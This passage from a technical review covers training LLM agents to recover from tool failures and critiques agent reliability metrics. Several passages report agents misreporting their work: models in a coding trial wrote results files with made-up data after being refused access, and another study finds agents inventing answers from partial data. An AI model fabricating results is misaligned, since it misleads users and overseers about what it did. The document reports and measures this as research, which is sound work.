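| 4. No route left | 5 | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| 5. Mixture | 5 | 30% / 45% / 25% |

The agent earned no separate reward for stopping correctly. The existing benchmarks give no credit on a task that nobody can complete, and Chen, Nguyen and colleagues feared that a separate reward would teach the agent to stop too soon, as some rewards for abstaining do. An agent that stops correctly keeps only its partial credit, which is what it would earn if it took the same actions and then falsely claimed success. During training, the share of runs that the agent handed to a person rose from 23.7% to 33.3%, but this figure doesn't separate justified handovers from needless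 ones. The final tests didn't include the stop scenario.

### Recovery notes and what training added

An untrained model seldom recovers from tool failures by chance, so reinforcement learning has few successful recoveries to reinforce. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore put notes in the prompt during training. The notes list alternative tools and give rules, such as to retry at least once and to hand over only when every alternative has failed. The notes also include estimates, based on earlier runs, of how often the agent still succeeded after each type of error from each tool. Developers can keep the notes after training or remove them.

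The table shows success on 402 retail tasks that were not used in training. The extra tools in the last column provide more ways to get the same information.

| Model | Clean | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| 4B, notes only | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| 4B, training only | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| 4B, training and notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
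| 8B, untrained | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.4% |
| 8B, notes only | 57.2% | 39.3% | 41.2% |
| 8B, training only | 56.8% | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| 8B, training and notes | 59.4% | 41.4% | 44.6% |

Training and notes together doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate under faults with the original tools, a gain of 20.7 points. Notes alone raised it by 16.8 points without changing the model. Training alone raised it by 6.3 points, so the model retained some skill after the notes were removed. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

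After each test run, the software updated the estimates in the notes based on whether the benchmark scored the run as a success, information that a deployed agent might lack. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 tasks, including the training tasks, notes with these updates raised the untrained 4B model's success rate under faults from 23.2% to 41.6%. Notes with frozen estimates raised it to 37.8%. Notes with only the list of alternatives and the rules, and no information from earlier runs, raised it to 33.7%, so most of the benefit came from fairly plain instructions.

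A 40% fault rate is a deliberate stress test. When only 5% of calls failed, the untrained model completed 53.2% of tasks and the trained model with notes completed 62.2%. This 9-point difference is smaller than the one at the 40% fault rate, but still useful.

The skill learned on retail tasks transferred weakly. Without notes, training raised success under faults from 30.7% to 33.4% on airline tasks, from 13.5% to 15.0% (three more tasks out of 200) on a general test of tool calls, and from 19.3% to 20.2% on telecom tasks. In all three cases, notes written for the new domain helped the untrained model more than retail training did.

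### Fission-GRPO: practice from the model's own failures

An agent can also cause errors itself, for example by sending a tool an invalid parameter. Ordinary GRPO makes such a call less likely but doesn't train the model to recover from it. In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turn each failed attempt into a new training problem.

1. The model makes eight attempts at a task, and the software updates it with GRPO as usual.
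2. The software picks out the attempts with a badly formatted or incorrect call. It adds an error message to each. A badly formatted call gets a standard message. For an incorrect call, a second model that can see the correct one writes the message.
3. The trained model continues several times from the failed call and its error message. A second GRPO update reinforces the better continuations.

The software uses the newest failures first, so the model trains on errors it still makes. When all eight attempts at a task fail, the error message often lets some of the continuations succeed, so the method can still use that task for training.

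On a multi-turn test of tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 28.75% before training, 42.75% after GRPO and 46.75% after Fission-GRPO. With Fission-GRPO, the recovery rate, measured over runs with at least one error, averaged 5.7 points higher than with GRPO. Success without any error also rose by 1.75 points. GRPO with the same number of updates reached only 41.75%, so extra computation doesn't explain the result.

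The wording of the error message mattered more than the extra practice. When every failure got the same generic message, the score was 44.00%, so specific messages account for 2.75 points of the 4-point gain. Zhang and colleagues instructed the second model not to reveal the answer, and human raters judged 96% of a sample acceptable. But one of the paper's examples of a suitable message gives the correct value for a parameter. Some real services return messages that detailed, but an agent trained this way may do less well with services that return only an error code.

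Multi-turn reinforcement learning can improve how well agents correct failed tool calls, even without training on injected failures. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), models continued from 191 failed calls. The base model corrected 27.2% of them in its next action, and the trained model corrected 41.4%.

### PALADIN and its baseline

The largest reported gain in this area is PALADIN's increase in recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86% (89.68% in the paper's results table). The 23.75% figure is for Gemma-3-12B without additional training, so the gain combines the effects of learning to use the tools, learning to recover, and getting help during the test.

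To build the training data, Vuddanti and colleagues cut tool-use records at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery. During the test, software also matches each error to the most similar of more than 55 stored cases and supplies the recovery action for it. The stages contribute as follows:

| Agent | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.75% |
| Trained on successful runs | 32.76% |
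| PALADIN without stored cases | 61.4% |
| PALADIN with stored cases | 89.68% |

Recovery training therefore adds about 29 points over training on successful runs, and the stored cases add another 28. An agent that used CRITIC, a method for criticising tool calls at run time, recovered from 76.34% of failures when it could consult recovery instructions 70% of the time, a higher rate than PALADIN's without its stored cases.

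GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the test may favour recoveries in GPT-5's style. The published results don't include a separate score for tasks without injected failures.

### Changing the error message instead of the model

Agents may fail to recover because of how they receive the error. It normally appears inside the tool's result, within a long conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), five of six open models retried a call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. When the software removed the failed call and restated the error as a note in the user's message, those five almost always responded correctly.

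That format kept Llama-3.1-8B from stopping after errors it couldn't fix, even when the note told it not to call any more tools. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases. Putting the note in a new user message after the failed call restored stopping in 59 of 60, so Woo and colleagues used that format and kept the failed call in the conversation.

They built this into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark with temporary and permanent tool faults. Success on faults with an error message rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Success did not detectably change when nothing failed. On the 24 tasks that Kraishan used to study loud and quiet failures, the same software had no measurable effect (−1.1 and +0.5 points).

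Delivery alone doesn't explain the ToolMaze gain, because the note also includes advice on whether to retry, correct the call or stop. In controlled tests with identical advice, placing it in a new message still worked better than placing it in the tool result for 10 of 13 models, so position also matters. But the software inferred the fault type from the error text, and it gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program that was given each fault's type scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the less effective position.

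The two test sets also measure different things. In ToolMaze, an agent passes a task with a permanent fault by stopping. Kraishan's tasks require the right final state after many turns, which one better decision may not achieve. The software also gave no advice about missing tools in these tasks.

In a small trial with a coding agent, the note improved honesty. When a data service refused access, two models reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note. Without the note, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and the other in 50%, and they wrote a results file with made-up data in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively.

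### What to train and what to program

Information about particular tools belongs mostly in the surrounding software, because developers know which search services are interchangeable and can update a list when a provider withdraws one, without retraining the model. The large gains from notes and stored cases suggest that models can often carry out a recovery they wouldn't choose unprompted, just as the word "Wait" prompted models to correct their own reasoning.

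Software should also check whether a retry is safe. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an error message never takes effect, so repeating it can't duplicate anything. An agent trained there might pay twice for a flight if the first payment went through but the call timed out. Woo and colleagues recommend advising a retry only for calls that read data, are harmless to repeat, or are protected by the system against duplication. For any other call, the program must first check whether the original took effect.

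Training helps more when a failure produces no error message. In Chen, Nguyen and colleagues' results, notes raised success by 25 points after server errors but lowered it by 4.6 points when a tool returned a wrong value. Adding training to the notes raised success by a further 3.6 points after server errors and 10.5 points with wrong values. Training also added 10 to 13 points after refused access and changed data formats. These are single estimates from one trained model, but the pattern is plausible because a rule can respond to a server error, whereas the agent has to compare a wrong price with something else to detect it.

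### Could these tests have detected a clean cost?

Most of these studies report that clean performance held steady or improved. Their tests could rule out a large loss but not a small one.

| Study and model | Clean score without fault training | With fault training | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 4B with notes | 65.3% | 63.9% | 5 |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 8B without notes | 58.3% | 56.8% | 1 |
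| Chen, Cai and colleagues, 8B, retail | 46.5% | 47.6% | 4 |
| LongCat, VitaBench | 28.6% | 29.3% | 4 |
| LongCat, τ²-Bench | 87.1% | 88.2% | 4 |

For the 4B model with notes, the difference of −1.4 points has a margin of error of roughly ±1.7 points, based on the variation between the five attempts. The result is therefore consistent with either no real loss or a real loss of 3 points on these tasks. For two agents that each succeed about 64% of the time, reducing the margin to ±1 point would take nearly 18,000 independent runs of each, though comparing them task by task would take fewer.

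Chen, Cai and colleagues compared their method with the same reinforcement learning without injected faults, using two model sizes and six domains. Training with faults gave higher clean scores in all 12 comparisons, by 0.5 to 3 points. LongCat's clean scores also rose slightly, while its scores under faults rose from 13.3% to 20.5% on VitaBench and from 62.2% to 67.1% on τ²-Bench. These consistent gains are hard to reconcile with a general loss of several points in clean scores.

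However, the 12 comparisons involve only two models trained with faults, and each trained model in Bench2Robust comes from a single training run. Repeating the tests would measure each model more precisely, but another training run might produce a better or worse one.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses. With no faults, the untrained 4B model used about 88,000 tokens per task, and the trained model with notes used about 105,000, or 19% more. Most of the increase came from the notes, since the untrained model with notes used 103,000.

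## Metrics of reliability and resilience

Studies of fault training usually report an agent's success rate with working tools and its success rate with faulty ones. Researchers then combine the two into a single measure of resilience, and the formula they choose can change which of two agents scores higher.

### Gaps, ratios and weak agents

The robustness gap subtracts one success rate from the other, and the robustness ratio divides them:

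gap = clean rate − rate under the disturbance

ratio = min(rate under the disturbance / clean rate, 1)

An agent whose task success rate falls from 50% to 45% under faults has a gap of 5 points and a ratio of 0.90. One whose rate falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 0.75. The first agent scores better on both measures, even though the second completes more tasks under faults (60 of 100, compared with 45).

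Published results also show that the ratio of task completion with faults to completion without them can favor a weaker model, because it has fewer successes to lose. On the telecom tasks that Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used, faults lowered the completion rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 21.1% to 19.3% and that of GLM-4.7 from 89.5% to 68.4%. The Qwen model has the better ratio, 0.91 against 0.76, although GLM-4.7 completed more than three times as many tasks under faults.

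Capping the ratio at 1 causes a smaller distortion. Suppose faults have no effect on two models, but chance gives one a ratio of 1.1 and the other 0.9. The cap lowers their average from 1.0 to 0.95, which looks like a small loss. Reporting both success rates avoids all these problems.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds with probability p each time and the runs are independent, pass^k equals p^k, so an agent that completes every task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth has the same average success rate but a pass^8 of 90%.

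*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It completed 61% of a set of retail tasks on a single attempt, and 25% of them on every one of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so some tasks must have been much easier for the model than others.

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs agree, regardless of whether they succeed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues define it as

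consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ.

An earlier version of the study had a mistake in this calculation, which readers pointed out. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page about the study, shows the older formula:

1 − (sample variance) / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

The sample variance divides by the number of runs minus one, so with five runs it is always 1.25 times the old formula's denominator. The result is negative whenever the runs have different outcomes, and the software raises it to zero. The old formula therefore gave the same score to four successes out of five as to three. The corrected formula gives them different scores, but five runs are still few, and a task that succeeds half the time at random averages 0.2 when it should score 0.

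Consistency is as high for repeated failure as for repeated success, so a task with a 10% success rate scores 0.64, the same as one with a 90% success rate. This can make a model look better when reinforcement learning has narrowed the range of problems it can solve. In the earlier example, the model went from solving each of ten problems 40% of the time to solving six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.78, and about half of the new score comes from the four problems it can no longer solve.

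Measures of variation have a similar weakness, because a model that fails nearly every long task has little variation in its results. Khanal and colleagues compared how much the success rates of ten open models varied among short tasks and among long ones. From short to long tasks, the variance at least doubled for the strongest models but rose by at most 26% for the middling ones. They interpret the larger increase as a sign of capability.

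### Recovery rate, time to recovery and lost performance

The recovery rate is the share of faulted or mistaken runs that still reach the goal:

recovery rate = recovered runs / runs with a fault or mistake

An agent can have a higher recovery rate than another and still complete fewer tasks. If one agent makes a mistake in 40 of 100 runs and repairs 30 of them, its recovery rate is 75% and it completes 90 tasks. If another makes a mistake in 10 of 100 runs and repairs 5, its recovery rate is only 50%, but it completes 95 tasks. The second agent's rate may also be lower because it avoided the mistakes that are easy to repair. Starting both agents from the same set of mistakes makes their recovery rates comparable.

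Studies also differ in how they define the goal. Kraishan counts a recovery only if every recorded field matches the agent's fault-free run. An attempt that matches nine fields out of ten is counted as a failure, whether the tenth is a seat preference or a payment.

Kraishan's measure of effort is the nearest thing in these studies to a time to recovery:

extra steps = steps in the faulted run − average steps in fault-free runs of the same task

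The delay caused by a fault can be measured as the number of steps a faulted run takes beyond the fault-free average. If fault-free runs take 6 and 8 steps, the average is 7, so a faulted run of 10 steps means the fault added 3. But an agent that gives up after 2 steps scores −5, which looks efficient. Averaging only over recovered runs excludes such failures, but it makes an agent that recovers only from easy faults look fast. The share of faults repaired within a fixed number of steps avoids both problems.

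A single measure can also combine the depth of a failure with its length. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed one in 2003 for communities hit by earthquakes, and engineers call it the resilience triangle:

lost performance = ∫ [normal performance − performance at time t] dt

If performance drops by 60 points and then recovers evenly over 10 steps, the lost area is a triangle measuring ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 point-steps. If performance stays at its lowest level for 10 steps before recovering at the same rate, the loss is 600 + 300 = 900 point-steps.

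A drop of 10 points that lasts 30 steps also has an area of 300 point-steps. If a service starts at 100 and needs at least 50 to function, only the 60-point drop causes an outage. A permanent fault has no end point, so its area depends on when the researchers stop measuring. The measure suits a service that handles many requests, where performance can be the share completed each hour. It is harder to apply to a single booking, which usually has no meaningful score at every step.

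Khanal and colleagues give partial credit on long tasks. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, preserving the data 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that completes only the first two parts scores 0.60. As tasks grew from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

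The Graceful Degradation Score measures only part of graceful degradation, because an agent that reports the unfinished parts of a task gets the same score as one that invents results for them.

### Confidence and harm

An agent that knows when it is likely to fail can ask for help. Calibration compares its stated confidence with its success rate. The software sorts tasks into bins by confidence and calculates

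calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose an agent is 90% confident on ten tasks and completes seven, then 50% confident on ten others and completes five. Its calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.90.

An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. Discrimination, a separate metric, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This agent scores 0.5 because every pair is tied.

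The Brier score combines the two properties:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is one minus the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79. A second agent with the same success rate scores 0.97 if it states 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures. Its calibration is worse, at about 0.88, but a user deciding which results to check would prefer it.

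For harm, Rabanser and colleagues have a language model look for broken rules in each run and grade the worst one as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A score that subtracts the violation rate times mean severity from 1 can hide rare, severe failures. An agent with eight low-severity violations in 100 runs, such as misplaced files with a severity of 0.25, scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. An agent with two high-severity violations in 100 runs, such as deleted databases with a severity of 1, gets the same score. The mean of the worst 1% of runs, a form of conditional value at risk, would distinguish the two agents.

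Reliability metrics can't detect a severe failure that didn't occur during testing. If an agent causes no severe harm in 300 independent runs, its true rate of severe harm could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without an incident.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide severe failures. A draft scheme for certifying agents at banks, in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), goes further by denying certification to any agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, even if its average performance is high. The certificate covers only stated conditions, and new tools or a model update can void it.

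### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues applied 12 metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover the GPT-6 generation.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, code or files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. An error in the answer key can make an agent that solved the task look wrong and overconfident.

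Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word, which removes most deliberate randomness. In further tests, they reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats and tool interfaces, and injected tool faults. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

Besides outcome consistency, they measured whether successful methods and costs were repeatable. One metric compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another compares the order:

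order consistency = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer one)

The sequences "search, compare, pay" and "search, pay" differ by one edit out of three steps, so they score 0.67. Resource consistency is exp(−standard deviation / mean), with the ratio averaged over measures such as cost and time. If cost is the only measure and its standard deviation is half its mean, the score is 0.61.

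| Dimension | Metrics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Faults, changed formats, reworded requests | Faults and formats near the maximum, rewording varies by model |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration better, discrimination mixed |
| Safety | Share of runs without violations, severity | Fewer violations in recent models |

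The overall score is the mean of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It rose only slightly over the period, while accuracy rose steadily. The score's rise was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

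Calibration improved most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but for most models low confidence still identified failures no better than chance. Discrimination stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common safety violation on τ-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained models for calibration and safety but not for consistency. Consistency may therefore be low because training didn't reward it. The companies keep their training methods secret, so the researchers couldn't test this explanation.

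The formulas may also explain some of the slow progress in reliability. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90%, its outcome consistency is 0.64 at both rates. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, so they had little room to rise. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is convincing for repeated success and for predicting individual failures, but the size of the lag in the overall score is less informative.

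### Is reliability redundant in a capable enough system?

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because agents remain far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep introducing harder ones. They accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for a perfectly accurate agent, which would automatically be consistent and could be certain of every answer.

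Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different precautions. If an agent always fails on the same known tasks, its developers can fix those failures or send the tasks to a person, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. An accurate agent may also do badly when a user rephrases a request.

The objection is stronger when accuracy is higher. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.96 without separate training for it. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. But high accuracy in ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how an agent handles rare faults or how severe its remaining failures are.

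Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and training for consistency could discourage an agent from exploring new strategies.

### Why fault robustness looked nearly perfect

In a Princeton study, most of the 15 models had a fault robustness near 1. *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, concludes that agents "handle genuine technical failures gracefully". In Bench2Robust, however, faults lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set.

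Much of the difference probably comes from how few failures reached the agents. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of calls. In their published pseudocode, the program around the tool then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

The paper's text says the agent makes these retries, but in the pseudocode the program makes them. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agent saw only about 2% of calls fail. An agent that makes ten calls would then have a 19% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even if every failure ruined the run, the agent's robustness ratio would be about 0.81. If half of them did, it would be about 0.90.

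The faults were also relatively mild. About 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, which produce an explicit error. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. No tool stayed unavailable for a whole run, and no fault replaced a correct value with a plausible wrong one.

Measured resilience depends heavily on the type of fault tested. Zhou and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model recovered in 47.7% of cases when a tool timed out once, but in only 14.6% when the error persisted across retries. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found that recovery rates fell by around 37% when the tool's output was wrong but carried no error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents invented answers in up to 38% of cases when a fault returned partial data, but mostly reported the failure honestly when they were denied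 access.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) found that success fell more steeply under tool faults than under changes to the request, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording was the more serious weakness. Several of the harsher tests used small or open models, and stronger models may lose less. The near-perfect score is good evidence that capable agents cope with occasional explicit errors, but not that they cope with frequent, lasting or silent ones.

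### Expected Recovery Regret

A recovery rate doesn't show how much better an agent could have done. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, measure the distance from the best possible recovery policy π*:

ERR(π) = L(π) − L(π*)

Expected Recovery Regret (ERR) is an agent's expected total loss over a run, L, minus the best policy's. Each unresolved tool failure adds 1 to the loss, and each step adds a smaller amount for the tokens it used. Losses at each step count 10% less than those at the step before. If an agent's L is 4 and the best policy's is 1, the agent's ERR is 3.

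Nobody knows the best policy, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu estimate regret from an efficiency score (ES) that developers can observe:

ES = RR / (1 + λC)

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ)

RR is the share of runs that succeed, C is the token cost as a fraction of the highest observed, λ is 0.5 and γ, the discount on later steps, is 0.9. The predicted regret is therefore 10 × (1 − ES), where ES is the efficiency score. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs with a C of 0.2 has an ES of 0.73 and a predicted regret of 2.7.

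They tested five ways of handling failures, using open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Efficiency score | Predicted regret | Observed regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 |
| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The efficiency score's predictions were within 5% of the observed values. Two other ways of combining success and cost had errors of 12% to 31%, but they ranked the five methods in the same order, so the efficiency score had no advantage for choosing the best method.

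The derivation assumes that the cost of each step has an upper limit, that a slightly worse fault causes only a slightly larger loss, and that the pattern of faults stays the same over time. Loss must also grow roughly in proportion to failures and their cost, and costs must not vary much between runs. When Vuddanti and Chittiprolu increased this variation, rare, high-cost recoveries dominated the average and the formula underestimated regret. The formula can also fail if a tool changes during a run, if retries have almost no cost, or if one repair changes the conditions for later ones.

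The close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure observed regret against the best policy they evaluated, so that policy's regret should be zero, but the lowest regret listed is 1.87, for FORTIFY. If FORTIFY were the reference policy, CRITIC's observed regret would be 1.58, less than half the prediction. An unlisted reference policy could explain this, but the paper doesn't mention one. The derivation also leaves an unknown constant in front of the formula, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu remove by rescaling the loss. The theory therefore supports a linear relationship but doesn't establish its slope.

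The score can also favour an agent that fails more often but has a lower cost. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs at a cost of 0.5 scores 0.72, while one that succeeds in 75% of runs at a cost of 0.05 scores 0.73, although it fails two and a half times as often.

### Comparing a peak-trained and a recovery-trained model

A fair comparison starts from the same base model and gives both versions the same training budget. It should include more than one training run of each. Both models then need the same tests:

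- **Clean success.** Several runs of every task without faults, reported as an average and as pass^k.
- **Success under faults.** Separate results for temporary and permanent faults, with and without an error message, at more than one fault rate.
- **Recovery.** The share of runs that reach the goal from an identical set of restored mistakes, within a fixed number of steps.
- **Honest stopping.** The share of impossible tasks on which the agent stops and reports the problem, alongside the share of possible tasks it abandons.
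- **Severe harm.** A count of serious incidents and the number of runs tested, with no averaging against minor ones.
- **Cost.** Tokens and tool calls per task, including failed runs.

A computer program should check the results where possible. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language-model judges sorted agents' behaviour into categories. Their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the judges compared the agents' answers with the known correct answers, their agreement rose to 0.91.

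*Outcome Monitors* (2026) is a good example of how to compare reliability statistically. It tests agents with and without advice about silent faults on the same 80 workflows, and mixes the two kinds of run in random order so that a change in the model provider's service doesn't affect only one kind. Its main statistical test, the exact McNemar test, uses only the workflows on which the two outcomes differ.

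Suppose that, of 400 clean tasks, 30 are solved only by the peak-trained model and 20 only by the recovery-trained one. The recovery-trained model scores 2.5 points lower, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 20% of the time if the models were equally good. The margin of error is ±3.5 points, so the recovery-trained model's true difference could range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.

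The scores then give a break-even point, like the one between booking policies A and B:

break-even share = clean loss / (clean loss + gain under faults)

For the 4-billion-parameter model in Bench2Robust, with recovery notes and the original tools, training lowered clean success by 1.4 points and raised success under faults by 3.9 points. The gain offsets the loss when 26% of tasks have faults. This break-even share is uncertain because the results are consistent with a clean loss of zero or of 3 points. Even with the gain under faults held at 3.9 points, the share could be anything from zero to about 43%.
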